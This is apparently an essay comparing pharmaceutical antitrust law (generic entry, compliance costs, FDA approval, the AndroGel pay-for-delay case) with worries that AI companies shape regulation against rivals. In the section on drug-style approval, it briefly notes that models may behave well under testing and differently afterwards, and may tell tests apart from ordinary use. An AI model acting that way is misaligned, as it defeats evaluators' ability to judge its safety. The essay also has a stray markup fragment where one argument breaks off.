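# What pharmaceutical antitrust cases show about AI companies shaping their own regulation

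## Drug competition, antitrust law and the worry about AI rules

Pharmaceutical antitrust is the part of competition law that deals with how drug companies keep rivals out of their markets. Most disputes are between a brand-name company, which develops and usually patents a new medicine, and generic companies, which want to sell a cheaper equivalent as soon as patents no longer block it. Brand-name companies have used patents, safety rules, petitions to regulators and deals with rivals to delay generic competition. Some of these tactics were lawful and others were not, and American courts have spent decades working out the difference. Critics of the leading AI companies similarly worry that these companies will help write the rules for AI, and that the rules will hold back their competitors. The companies reply that the technology's dangers are real and require rules.

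### How a generic reaches the market

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, which takes several rounds of clinical trials. *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that estimates of the average cost of bringing a drug to market range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

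The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 spares generic companies most of that expense. A generic company files an abbreviated application showing that its product has the same active ingredient as an approved drug and works equivalently in the body. It relies on the brand-name company's earlier trials to show safety and effectiveness.

The brand-name company must list the patents that cover its drug, and the FDA publishes them in a register called the Orange Book. A generic applicant must then either state that no patent is listed or take a position on each one that is. It can say that the patent has expired, that it will wait for the patent to expire, or that the patent is invalid or not infringed by its own product. This last option, called a "paragraph IV certification", usually leads to a lawsuit. The law treats the filing as an artificial act of infringement so that the two companies can litigate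 before the generic goes on sale.

The patent holder has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months, even though no judge has yet assessed the patent. The FDA can approve the generic sooner if the generic company wins in court within that time, but generally has to wait until the patent expires if the patent holder wins. If the case is unresolved after 30 months, the FDA may approve the generic anyway, and the generic company must decide whether to wait for the outcome or launch "at risk" of losing later.

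Challenging a patent is expensive, so the Act rewards the first company to file a paragraph IV challenge. For 180 days from that company's first sale, the FDA delays approval of other generics. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), cited an estimate that this period could be worth several hundred million dollars. The brand-name drug stays on sale, so the first filer has one competitor instead of many. If the first filer forfeits the 180 days, no other company can claim them, which gives the brand-name company a strong reason to settle with that one challenger.

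*Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) finds that additional patents delay generic competition less than their number would suggest. The asthma drug Singulair, approved in 1998, had one patent, and a generic won approval on the day it expired, about fourteen years later. Esbriet, a lung drug approved in 2014, eventually had twenty patents that could have kept generics out for nearly nineteen years, but one arrived after eight. Across small-molecule drugs (those with simple chemical structures), Durvasula and Ouellette found that patents per drug rose sharply over four decades while the average time without a generic stayed roughly constant, because patent challenges also increased. They estimate that litigating these patents costs roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year. The number of legal obstacles alone is therefore poor evidence of how long rivals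 were kept out, though the obstacles can still be costly for everyone.

### The Sherman Act and who can sue

Hatch-Waxman sets the timetable for generic drugs to enter the market. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, governs how the companies may act against each other or cooperate along the way.

Section 1 of the Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so it takes at least two parties to break it. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Antitrust Law* (2025), courts condemn a few types of agreement outright, such as price fixing between competitors who have no joint business. For most others they apply the "rule of reason", which means they consider the companies' market power and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *Actavis*, the Supreme Court chose this method for settlements in which a brand-name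 company pays a generic challenger to stay out of the market.

Section 2 applies to a company that acts alone. It prohibits monopolization, but a company does not violate it by dominating a market because customers prefer its products. A plaintiff must first show monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60% and substantial barriers to entry. The plaintiff must then show that the company excluded rivals by some means other than a better product or sharper business sense.

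Federal agencies, states and private parties can all bring these cases. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, and only it can seek criminal penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and covers everything the Sherman Act prohibits. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. According to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, though, private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and those who win can collect triple damages. They can also ask for an order to stop the conduct. In principle, an AI start-up that believes its larger rivals have conspired against it could bring the same kind of suit.

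### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Antitrust law mostly concerns what companies do in markets. The worry about AI also concerns what companies do in legislatures and agencies. The usual term for this is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers rules or regulators toward its own interests and away from the public's.

The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was attacking the view that governments regulate simply to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have long equated the two. Stigler's famous sentence is too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists it as the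 prime example of his overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), holds the milder view that a rule can do good on balance for health or safety and still weaken competition. This view is more useful for AI because it does not require assuming from the start that a safety rule is a fraud.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that people often seek relief through regulation rather than from it. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol. As the Independent Institute retells it, Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol evil, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws raised their incomes. In Yandle's terms, the "Baptists" behind a rule give it moral standing, while the "bootleggers" profit from it. In a passage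 that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints, Yandle wrote that industry and labor want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while the public believes the rule serves only the common good.

The Baptists can be right about a rule that also enriches the bootleggers, and a company can profit from a danger it sincerely fears. Accusations of capture can also be a tactic, and the essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes industries that use them to defeat regulation they don't want. So when an AI company backs a rule that would hurt its rivals, the theory is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rule is good.

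### Incumbents and challengers in AI

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. In AI the word mostly refers to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, also counts Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the dominant firms. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "Big AI" for a wider group that also includes Elon Musk's xAI, Apple, the chip maker Nvidia and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

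DeepSeek shows how unsettled these categories are, because R Street cites it as evidence that newcomers can still break in. DeepSeek develops open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run and modify them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also released prominent ones, and the French company Mistral has released others. Many smaller start-ups could not afford to train a frontier model and build on these models instead.

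Open-weight models resemble generic drugs in that they are cheaper to use and put pressure on the leading companies' prices. But a generic is by definition equivalent to a particular approved drug and relies on that drug's trials, while an open-weight model is a separate product, often with different strengths. The law also differs, since OpenAI cannot keep DeepSeek off the market for 30 months by filing a lawsuit. Any comparable barrier would have to come from a new rule, an agreement or control over something that rivals need.

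According to R Street, the lead in AI has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street argues that companies under such pressure may seek government protection. That is plausible, but R Street names no rule that an AI company has obtained this way. The same competition would also make a Section 2 case difficult, since no AI company obviously holds 60% of the market. Such a case is much easier to bring against the maker of a brand-name drug with no generic equivalent. If antitrust law has a large role in AI, it seems more likely to involve agreements between several leading companies than monopolization by one.

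### Who has compared AI companies with drug companies

Birhane and colleagues have made the fullest comparison so far, though it is loose. They identified 27 mechanisms through which companies can capture regulation, drawing partly on earlier work about tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI policy. Their parallels with the drug industry are political: close relationships with approval agencies, officials who move into industry jobs, marketing campaigns against regulation, and money for think tanks and patient groups. The study mentions antitrust law as one of several bodies of law that AI companies allegedly break or misread. It does not discuss pay-for-delay settlements, in which a brand-name company rewards a generic company for entering the market later.

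The counts need careful handling. Two people labelled each article independently, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, but Holyrood's headline, *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026), was less cautious.

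The two arguments that Birhane and colleagues found most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. Companies that argue this way want fewer rules. The drug cases also bear on a different worry, that companies welcome rules because of what the rules do to rivals. A company can oppose the rules that bind it and support those that bind others, but evidence that it opposes some rules doesn't show that it supports others.

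Other writers draw on other industries. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares debates over AI with those over tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) uses health insurance and airlines as examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The airline example is arguably closer to the fear about AI rules than anything in Birhane and colleagues' drug comparison, because the regulator itself kept newcomers out. Neither Birhane and colleagues nor R Street matches a particular drug antitrust case with a particular AI company practice, so any such pairing is an inference that needs its own justification.

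### Four claims inside one comparison

"AI companies are behaving like drug companies" can mean at least four things.

The worry about AI rules can be about costs. Peltzman noted that large companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and costly AI rules might burden start-ups in the same way. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company gains by making its competitors' business more expensive instead of improving its own product. Intent matters less here than who has to comply, what it costs them, and whether the rule exempts small developers.

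A claim about deals is different because it requires an agreement. In the drug cases, the agreement is a settlement that keeps a generic off the market. The closest parallel in AI is the proposal, much debated since September 2026, that frontier developers slow down together, perhaps with a law exempting their cooperation from antitrust liability. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Whether the parallel holds depends on what the companies would give up, what they would get in return, and whether outsiders would remain free to compete.

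A drug company may cite patient safety to obstruct a generic, and an AI company may cite catastrophic misuse to argue for limits on open-weight models. Either could be right on the facts. The claim that a company is using safety to shut out competitors holds only if the company exaggerates the danger, or if a less exclusionary rule would have dealt with the danger equally well.

The broadest claim, about lobbying, is the one that antitrust law can do least to address. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules for AI but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. American law, however, generally protects companies' efforts to shape policy. Under petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, a sincere attempt to influence government does not violate antitrust law even when a company means it to hurt a rival. The doctrine does not protect sham petitions,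 which are baseless filings that a company uses to burden a competitor through the process itself. An AI company could therefore win a rule that it intended to hurt its competitors without giving them an antitrust case.

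## How compliance and approval costs can favour established firms

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses when this happens and compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and then tries to earn the money back. Predatory pricing is risky because the large firm loses money faster than its smaller rivals do, and the later profits are uncertain.

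Raising rivals' costs is safer for a large firm than cutting prices to drive them out, because it can work even if the rivals stay in the market. A competitor with higher costs sells less, so the large firm can raise its price or take customers straight away. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard can shut rivals out while costing the large firm almost nothing.

A measure that applies to every firm can still hurt some more than others. In *Pennington*, one of the two cases that *Noerr-Pennington* petitioning immunity is named after, an industry-wide wage contract covered large and small mining firms alike. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis that the contract hurt the small firms more because they relied on labor, while the large ones relied on capital.

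### When a costly rule pays

Salop and Scheffman's model has one large firm and many small ones. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The large firm serves the remaining customers. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they supply less, and the large firm can charge more for the quantity it already sells. The rule usually raises the large firm's costs too, but if its sales stay the same, its profit still grows when the price rises by more than its average cost does.

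That average cost has a fixed part and a part that grows with each unit sold. Separating them gives a simple test. The firm gains if:

(price rise − added cost per unit) × units sold > fixed compliance cost

Suppose a firm sells 100 million units a year, and a new rule costs it $10 million in fixed expenses, such as lawyers and testing staff, plus 5 cents per unit. If the price rises by 20 cents, the firm earns an extra 15 cents per unit, or $15 million. After the fixed expenses, it is $5 million better off.

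Now suppose the law exempts small rivals and they keep selling at the old price, so the market price doesn't change. The firm pays the extra 5 cents on each of its 100 million units plus the $10 million, and loses $15 million. Its compliance costs are the same in both cases. Anyone who claims that a rule enriches an incumbent therefore has to explain why the price would rise, or why customers would switch to the incumbent, an effect the formula leaves out.

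The price rise depends on how much the rule costs the rivals and how customers respond. Suppose the small firms together also sell 100 million units, and the rule adds 40 cents to the cost of each. Suppose also that a 1% higher price makes customers buy 0.5% less and small firms supply 1% more. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price then rises by half of the 40 cents, which is the 20-cent rise in the example. The price would rise less if customers were more willing to do without the product, and not at all if any increase would make them all stop buying.

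Unlike a cost that varies with output, a fixed cost gives a rival no reason to cut its output as long as it stays in business. But a rival that sells 2 million units and faces the same $10 million bill pays $5 per unit, against 10 cents for the large firm. A fixed cost therefore helps the large firm mainly by driving rivals out or keeping new ones from starting. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. Much of the cost of AI safety rules is probably fixed, because a company needs one safety framework whether its model has a thousand users or a hundred million. If so, the rules would damage competition by causing companies to close or never start, which would be harder to see than a price increase.

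Salop and Scheffman show that even a rule that raises all firms' costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits when other barriers already keep newcomers out. This happens only if customers have few alternatives and the rule raises the cost of an additional unit by more than it raises the average cost. The price can then go up by more than firms pay to comply.

Customers usually lose from such a price increase, but if a safety rule makes the product more valuable to them, they can be better off even at the higher price. An incumbent's profit from a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule was bad.

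A company's interest in a rule can also change once it has paid to comply. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi on a federal workplace standard for cotton dust. Viscusi wrote that the large firms stopped asking for changes once they complied, presumably because newcomers would now have to make the same investment. An AI company might likewise oppose a reporting law before it passes and defend it after complying, without having changed its mind about the danger AI poses.

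### Approval before sale

The costs discussed so far fall on companies that can sell while they comply, but under an approval system they must wait to sell. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system for frontier AI, describes it as one in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. While the company waits, it has expenses but no sales from that product, and the approval may never come.

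In the drug industry, the most visible charge is the application fee. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists it as $4,600,753 for fiscal year 2027 if the application needs clinical data, and half that if it doesn't. Once the drug is approved, the company also pays $416,857 a year for each product, up to five products per application. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt from the application fee.

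Small companies get some relief from FDA fees. The FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* page explains that the agency waives the fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees. An FDA slide presentation adds that the company must not already have an approved drug on the market, and that the waiver expires after a year. The waiver doesn't cover annual fees, but the agency can waive any fee that would be a significant barrier to innovation.

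The waiver removes only a small part of the cost of approval. A fee of $4.6 million is about 1% of the cost of a drug that took $460 million to develop, and many drugs cost more. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the main costs of approval come from the experiments that precede the decision. The fees may even help small companies. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the fee program's base revenue at about $1.5 billion for 2027, and the FDA credits the fees with speeding up its reviews. A start-up running out of money could gain more from a faster decision than it loses by paying the fee.

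Approval may also restrain large companies better than fines do, which tends to appeal to their critics. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have strong reasons to obey the law because they cannot sell without approval, whereas rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. If that is right, replacing approval with fines could also favor incumbents, because they can more easily afford to break the rules. Someone who wants both to restrain large companies and to keep the market open may have to decide which is worse, approval costs that keep new firms out or fines that large firms can absorb.

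### How established firms can gain without capturing the regulator

Large drug companies tend to get quicker approvals than small ones. Under George Stigler's theory, this would be a sign that the industry had steered the regulator. But a mathematical model by Carpenter, a political scientist, shows that the same pattern could appear even if no company had any influence and all companies made equally good products.

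In the model, a regulator watches trial results and updates its estimate of a drug's danger. The results are noisy, so the regulator benefits from waiting for more of them, but patients who want the drug put pressure on it in the meantime. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, and in the model a recall cannot undo that damage. The regulator therefore approves a drug only when the estimated danger falls below a threshold, which is stricter when the regulator is less sure of its estimate.

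This gives established companies their first advantage. The regulator learns something about a company from each application it files, such as how carefully the company manufactures its drugs. When a familiar company files again, the regulator starts with less uncertainty and can decide sooner. A newcomer with an identical drug and trial results waits longer. Carpenter found that, within limits, a familiar company can get a faster decision even if its safety record is worse than average, because the regulator still has less to learn about it than about a newcomer.

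The second advantage goes to the company that first treats a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing for new drugs once they have one that works for them. He points out that AIDS activists protested at the FDA while it was reviewing a new drug, but protested on Wall Street against the high prices of AIDS drugs. Suppose a disease affects 100,000 people and the first drug helps 60% of them, or 60,000 people. A second drug that also works for 60% would help only 24,000 of the 40,000 remaining patients, and a third would help 9,600. The regulator's incentive to approve quickly therefore drops most sharply between the first drug and the second. Large companies benefit more often because they can afford to develop drugs for new diseases and so are often first. In some versions of the model, the early drugs keep this advantage even when later ones are better.

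Delays in approval also favour established companies, which can live on income from their other products while they wait. The same delay may ruin a start-up with one drug and impatient investors.

If Carpenter is right that familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, much of that advantage should disappear once researchers account for how many applications each firm has filed before. An essay by the think tank IFP cites an analysis of 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, which attributed between 30% and 55% of large firms' advantage in approval times to familiarity with the process. This partly supports Carpenter, but it leaves 45% to 70% of the advantage to other causes, which could include better drugs, more money or political influence.

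The same essay reports that after the FDA moved some medical devices into a category with lighter review, entry by new firms increased by 200% and the quality of innovation improved without a loss of safety. IFP uses these findings to argue for opening up old FDA filings, and the FDA presumably chose devices it already thought were low-risk. Still, the increase in entry is large, and it suggests that approval can keep out companies whose products would have been fine.

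Carpenter's model treats the flow of applications as fixed, which he acknowledges is a weakness. Real companies develop fewer drugs when approval becomes harder, and companies that never apply would not appear in any comparison of approval times.

Parts of the drug-regulation model would probably carry over to an AI regulator. An agency that had already examined ten AI models from OpenAI would know how the company tests its systems and where its reports tend to lack detail, but would have no such knowledge of a new developer. The advantage of being first is harder to apply to AI, because patients with a working drug may stop lobbying for another one, while people who have one general-purpose AI model often want a better one within months. These inferences should carry less weight than the evidence on drugs.

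### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Twenty years after *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter and Ezell considered whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They argue that such regulation depends on conditions that medicine meets but frontier AI, so far, mostly doesn't. They take no position on whether approval has been good for medicine.

A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but other people can modify an AI model by training it further or building it into a larger system, and its risks may change each time. It is unclear which of these changes should count as a new product. An abandoned drug also tends to be harmless, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Approval might therefore have to start before training, so new companies would face this barrier when they have the least money.

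The regulator also needs tests that measure the danger. Doctors have known for decades how drugs damage the liver and how to detect it. For AI, many of the possible harms have never occurred, and some may not have been imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell also mention that a model could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. This concern has grown since they wrote, because recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. If nobody knows which tests are sufficient, small companies have to guess which ones to run, while companies with large budgets can run them all.

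Enforcement can also fall short, even at the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best when there are few companies, though they say no one has proved it. A regulator can keep track of a handful of large developers with compliance departments and proper records, but it would struggle with hundreds of small laboratories. If the suggestion is right, an AI regulator could come to prefer a concentrated industry for practical reasons, even if no company ever asked it to.

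The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that the United States already had an approval system in practice. An executive order had set up an officially voluntary evaluation process for frontier models. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the restriction, and Fable returned weeks later. OpenAI also delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato considers this system worse than formal licensing in some respects because it had no public standards or clear way to appeal.

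The controls appear to have hurt incumbents rather than protected them, because the companies that lost sales were the leading ones. How the controls were lifted is more worrying for small firms, because Anthropic did it through private talks with the White House, and a start-up might not have been able to get the meeting.

### Who the current AI laws cover

Current AI laws are much less demanding than drug approval. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mainly require disclosure, and companies can keep selling while they comply.

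New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law has a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports about their models and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also register with the state and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

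New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law a week after the portal opened. California's SB 53, which uses the same two thresholds, has been in force since January 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

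A federal law could replace some state rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. One set of rules should be cheaper to follow than several, and the saving would matter most to companies with small legal departments.

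The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The model's developer then has additional duties to test it and reduce its risks. Developers of general-purpose models below that threshold have lighter duties. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the Act exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements, but not if the developer makes money from them.

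The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million alternative makes the maximum fine a larger share of turnover for small firms. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, or 3%, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15%. Regulators don't have to impose the maximum, but an investor in a small company would have to consider it.

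### What compliance might cost

The Dispatch's *Regulations can create the monopolies they're meant to prevent* illustrates the problem of fixed costs with a $2 million compliance bill. The bill would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion a year and 20% at a start-up that earns $10 million. These figures don't measure the cost of any AI law.

The American thresholds make the 20% case unlikely, because the same bill would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. The fines also limit what a company would spend if it cared only about money. The maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, so such a company would not pay $50 million to avoid one. A company might spend more to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but the fines suggest that New York's law imposes costs roughly in the low millions, rather than the hundreds of millions that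 a drug company spends on trials.

The cost of computing is a much larger barrier to entry than either state's law. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Both assumptions are rough, and newer chips may be cheaper to use. But even if the real cost were a third of that estimate, a developer covered by these laws would have spent far more on training than it is likely to spend on reports.

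If drug-style approval required a company to hold back a finished model for six months, the company would still have to pay its staff and would lose much of the period in which its model was competitive. Because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders, a challenger could lose most of its advantage during the delay. So it makes little sense to cite the cost of approval as an argument against a reporting law, although people on both sides of the AI debate sometimes treat all regulation as the same.

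### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The closest good evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It took effect for large and small companies across the digital economy on the same day in May 2018, so researchers could compare the market just before and after.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and an index of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. This is a relative increase in the index, not a gain of 17 percentage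 points in any company's market share. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

The Dispatch cites the 17% as proof that the law "triggered immediate consolidation", but omits Johnson and colleagues' finding that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018. The changes persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. A rule can therefore push customers toward large suppliers quickly, perhaps because nobody wants to risk using an unfamiliar one in the first weeks. Whether customers stay seems to depend on how regulators enforce the rule.

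The Dispatch also reports that profits fell 12% at small information technology firms after the GDPR and 4.6% at large ones, which is evidence that the burden was uneven. But because the large firms lost money too, on average they did not meet Salop and Scheffman's condition for gaining from a rule, even though they became stronger relative to their small competitors. A company might accept lower profits if it expected the weaker competition to raise them later, though we can't tell from the profit figures alone whether it did.

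The Dispatch finds the same pattern in other industries, though the evidence is mixed. The FDA's analysis of a 2011 food safety law found that farms with sales between $25,000 and $250,000 would spend 6% of their sales on compliance. Farms keep about 10% of sales as income, so compliance would take more than half of it. The evidence from banking is weaker. The number of American community banks fell by 30% between 2012 and 2019, after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, but small banks had already been merging and closing for decades, so the decline doesn't show how much the law contributed.

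These findings may not fully apply to AI laws. The GDPR covered almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, and the food safety law reached small farms, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out nearly every AI company. If the earlier laws burdened small firms more because they had to do the same work as large ones, the AI laws should put small firms at much less of a disadvantage.

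### Do thresholds protect small companies?

Supporters of the current laws can object to the theory on the grounds that if only frontier developers have to comply, incumbents bear the costs and their small rivals pay nothing. This matches the case in the worked example where the incumbent loses $15 million. On this view, a company like Anthropic or OpenAI that supports such a law is accepting a cost that its smaller competitors avoid.

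I think the objection succeeds against the simplest version of the worry, which is that reporting laws will crush start-ups. -->

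## Paying a rival to stay out: drug patent settlements

In a pay-for-delay settlement, a brand-name drug company pays a generic company it has sued, and the generic company agrees to enter the market later. Lawyers also call this a reverse payment, because in most settlements the money goes to the side that sued. A costly rule can protect an incumbent without any such deal between companies.

A monopolist usually earns more than two competitors earn together, so the patent holder and the generic company can both make more money by delaying competition and sharing the extra profit. Otherwise the payment would look irrational, because the generic company usually has no claim for damages, and a patent holder that trusts its patent could wait for the judge to uphold it.

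### Why a patent holder would pay the company it is suing

Suppose a patent has 10 years left and both companies think there is a 50% chance that a court will uphold it. The generic enters at once if the court strikes it down and in year 10 if the court upholds it, so litigation brings entry at year 5 on average. The brand-name company earns $1 billion a year while it is the only seller and $200 million a year after the generic arrives. The generic company earns $100 million a year once it is selling. The example ignores legal costs and treats a dollar in year 10 as worth the same as a dollar today.

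| Outcome over 10 years | Brand-name company | Generic company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation (entry at year 5 on average) | $6.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Entry at year 8, no payment | $8.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Entry at year 8, $1 billion payment | $7.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $8.6 billion |

Moving entry from year 5 to year 8 earns the brand-name company an extra $2.4 billion and costs the generic company $300 million. Any payment between those two amounts leaves both companies better off than going to court. If the payment is $1 billion, the generic company makes $1.2 billion in total, more than the $1 billion it would have made by winning the case and selling for the full ten years.

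The companies' joint gain of $2.1 billion comes from buyers, who pay monopoly prices for three more years. Buyers probably lose more than that, since some patients and insurers who would have bought the drug at the lower price don't buy it.

If the companies could not exchange money, they would settle on entry at about year 5, because the patent has a 50% chance of surviving. The generic company would refuse any later date, and the brand-name company would refuse any earlier one. If the patent had an 80% chance of surviving, they would settle at about year 8. So the date alone can't show whether entry at year 8 is a fair compromise over a strong patent or a delay the brand-name company paid for to protect a weak one.

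### The AndroGel deal

The case that set the American rule involved AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Solvay Pharmaceuticals won FDA approval for it in 2000 and obtained a patent in 2003. Later that year Actavis, then called Watson, applied to sell a generic and challenged the patent. A second company, Paddock, did the same, and a third, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs in return for part of any profits. Solvay sued Actavis and Paddock.

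The FDA approved Actavis's generic thirty months later, but the companies settled in 2006. Actavis agreed not to sell it until August 31, 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, unless someone else launched a generic sooner. The other challengers made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay Paddock $12 million, Par $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, a total of $171 million to $270 million for Actavis.

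The companies described the money as payment for services. Actavis, for example, was to promote AndroGel to urologists. The FTC sued in 2009, alleging that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying its challengers not to compete.

Two lower courts dismissed the FTC's case. The appeals court applied the "scope of the patent" test, under which a settlement is lawful if it restricts competition no more than the patent itself could, unless the patent suit was a sham or the company got the patent by fraud. The settlement passed this test because it let Actavis enter the market before the patent expired.

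In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to three to reverse that decision in *FTC v. Actavis*. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that the test assumed the patent was valid, which was in dispute in the patent lawsuit. Only a valid patent gives its owner the right to exclude copies, and the settlement had prevented a judge from deciding whether Solvay's was valid. In the worked example, a court using the test would have allowed the companies to delay entry until year 10, although the generic had an even chance of entering at once.

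The FTC, by contrast, had asked for a "quick look" approach, under which courts would presume that a reverse payment was unlawful and the companies would have to justify it. The majority rejected this too, because some payments have innocent explanations. The brand-name company may be paying roughly what it saves in legal fees, or a fair price for real services. The Court instead chose the rule of reason, which requires the FTC to prove harm first.

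Courts are much harsher on agreements not to compete when no patent is involved. The *Actavis* majority cited an earlier case in which the Court had found an agreement to divide up territory "unlawful on its face". The drug companies faced a more lenient test because one of them held a patent that might have entitled it to exclude the other. AI developers that agreed to stay out of each other's markets would have no such patent. *Actavis* did not concern AI, but its reasoning suggests that their agreement would start from a weaker legal position than Solvay's.

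### What a large payment reveals

The majority thought judges in an antitrust case could usually avoid a second trial about the patent by looking at the payment. A company that pays far more than its legal costs, and gets nothing else of similar value, probably doubts that its patent will survive, so the size of an unexplained payment can serve as "a workable surrogate for a patent's weakness".

The dissent cites a study that put the cost of this kind of lawsuit at about $10 million. In the worked example, the brand-name company earns an extra $800 million a year by keeping the generic out, so it would recover that amount in less than five days. The smallest payment the generic company would accept for waiting until year 8 is thirty times the cost of the lawsuit, so saved legal fees could not explain a payment of that size.

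The majority also explained why paying one challenger doesn't attract others. Later challengers cannot claim the 180-day reward for filing first, and a lawsuit against them would start a new 30-month delay. Paying off the first challenger therefore removes the one with the most to gain and the earliest chance of entering.

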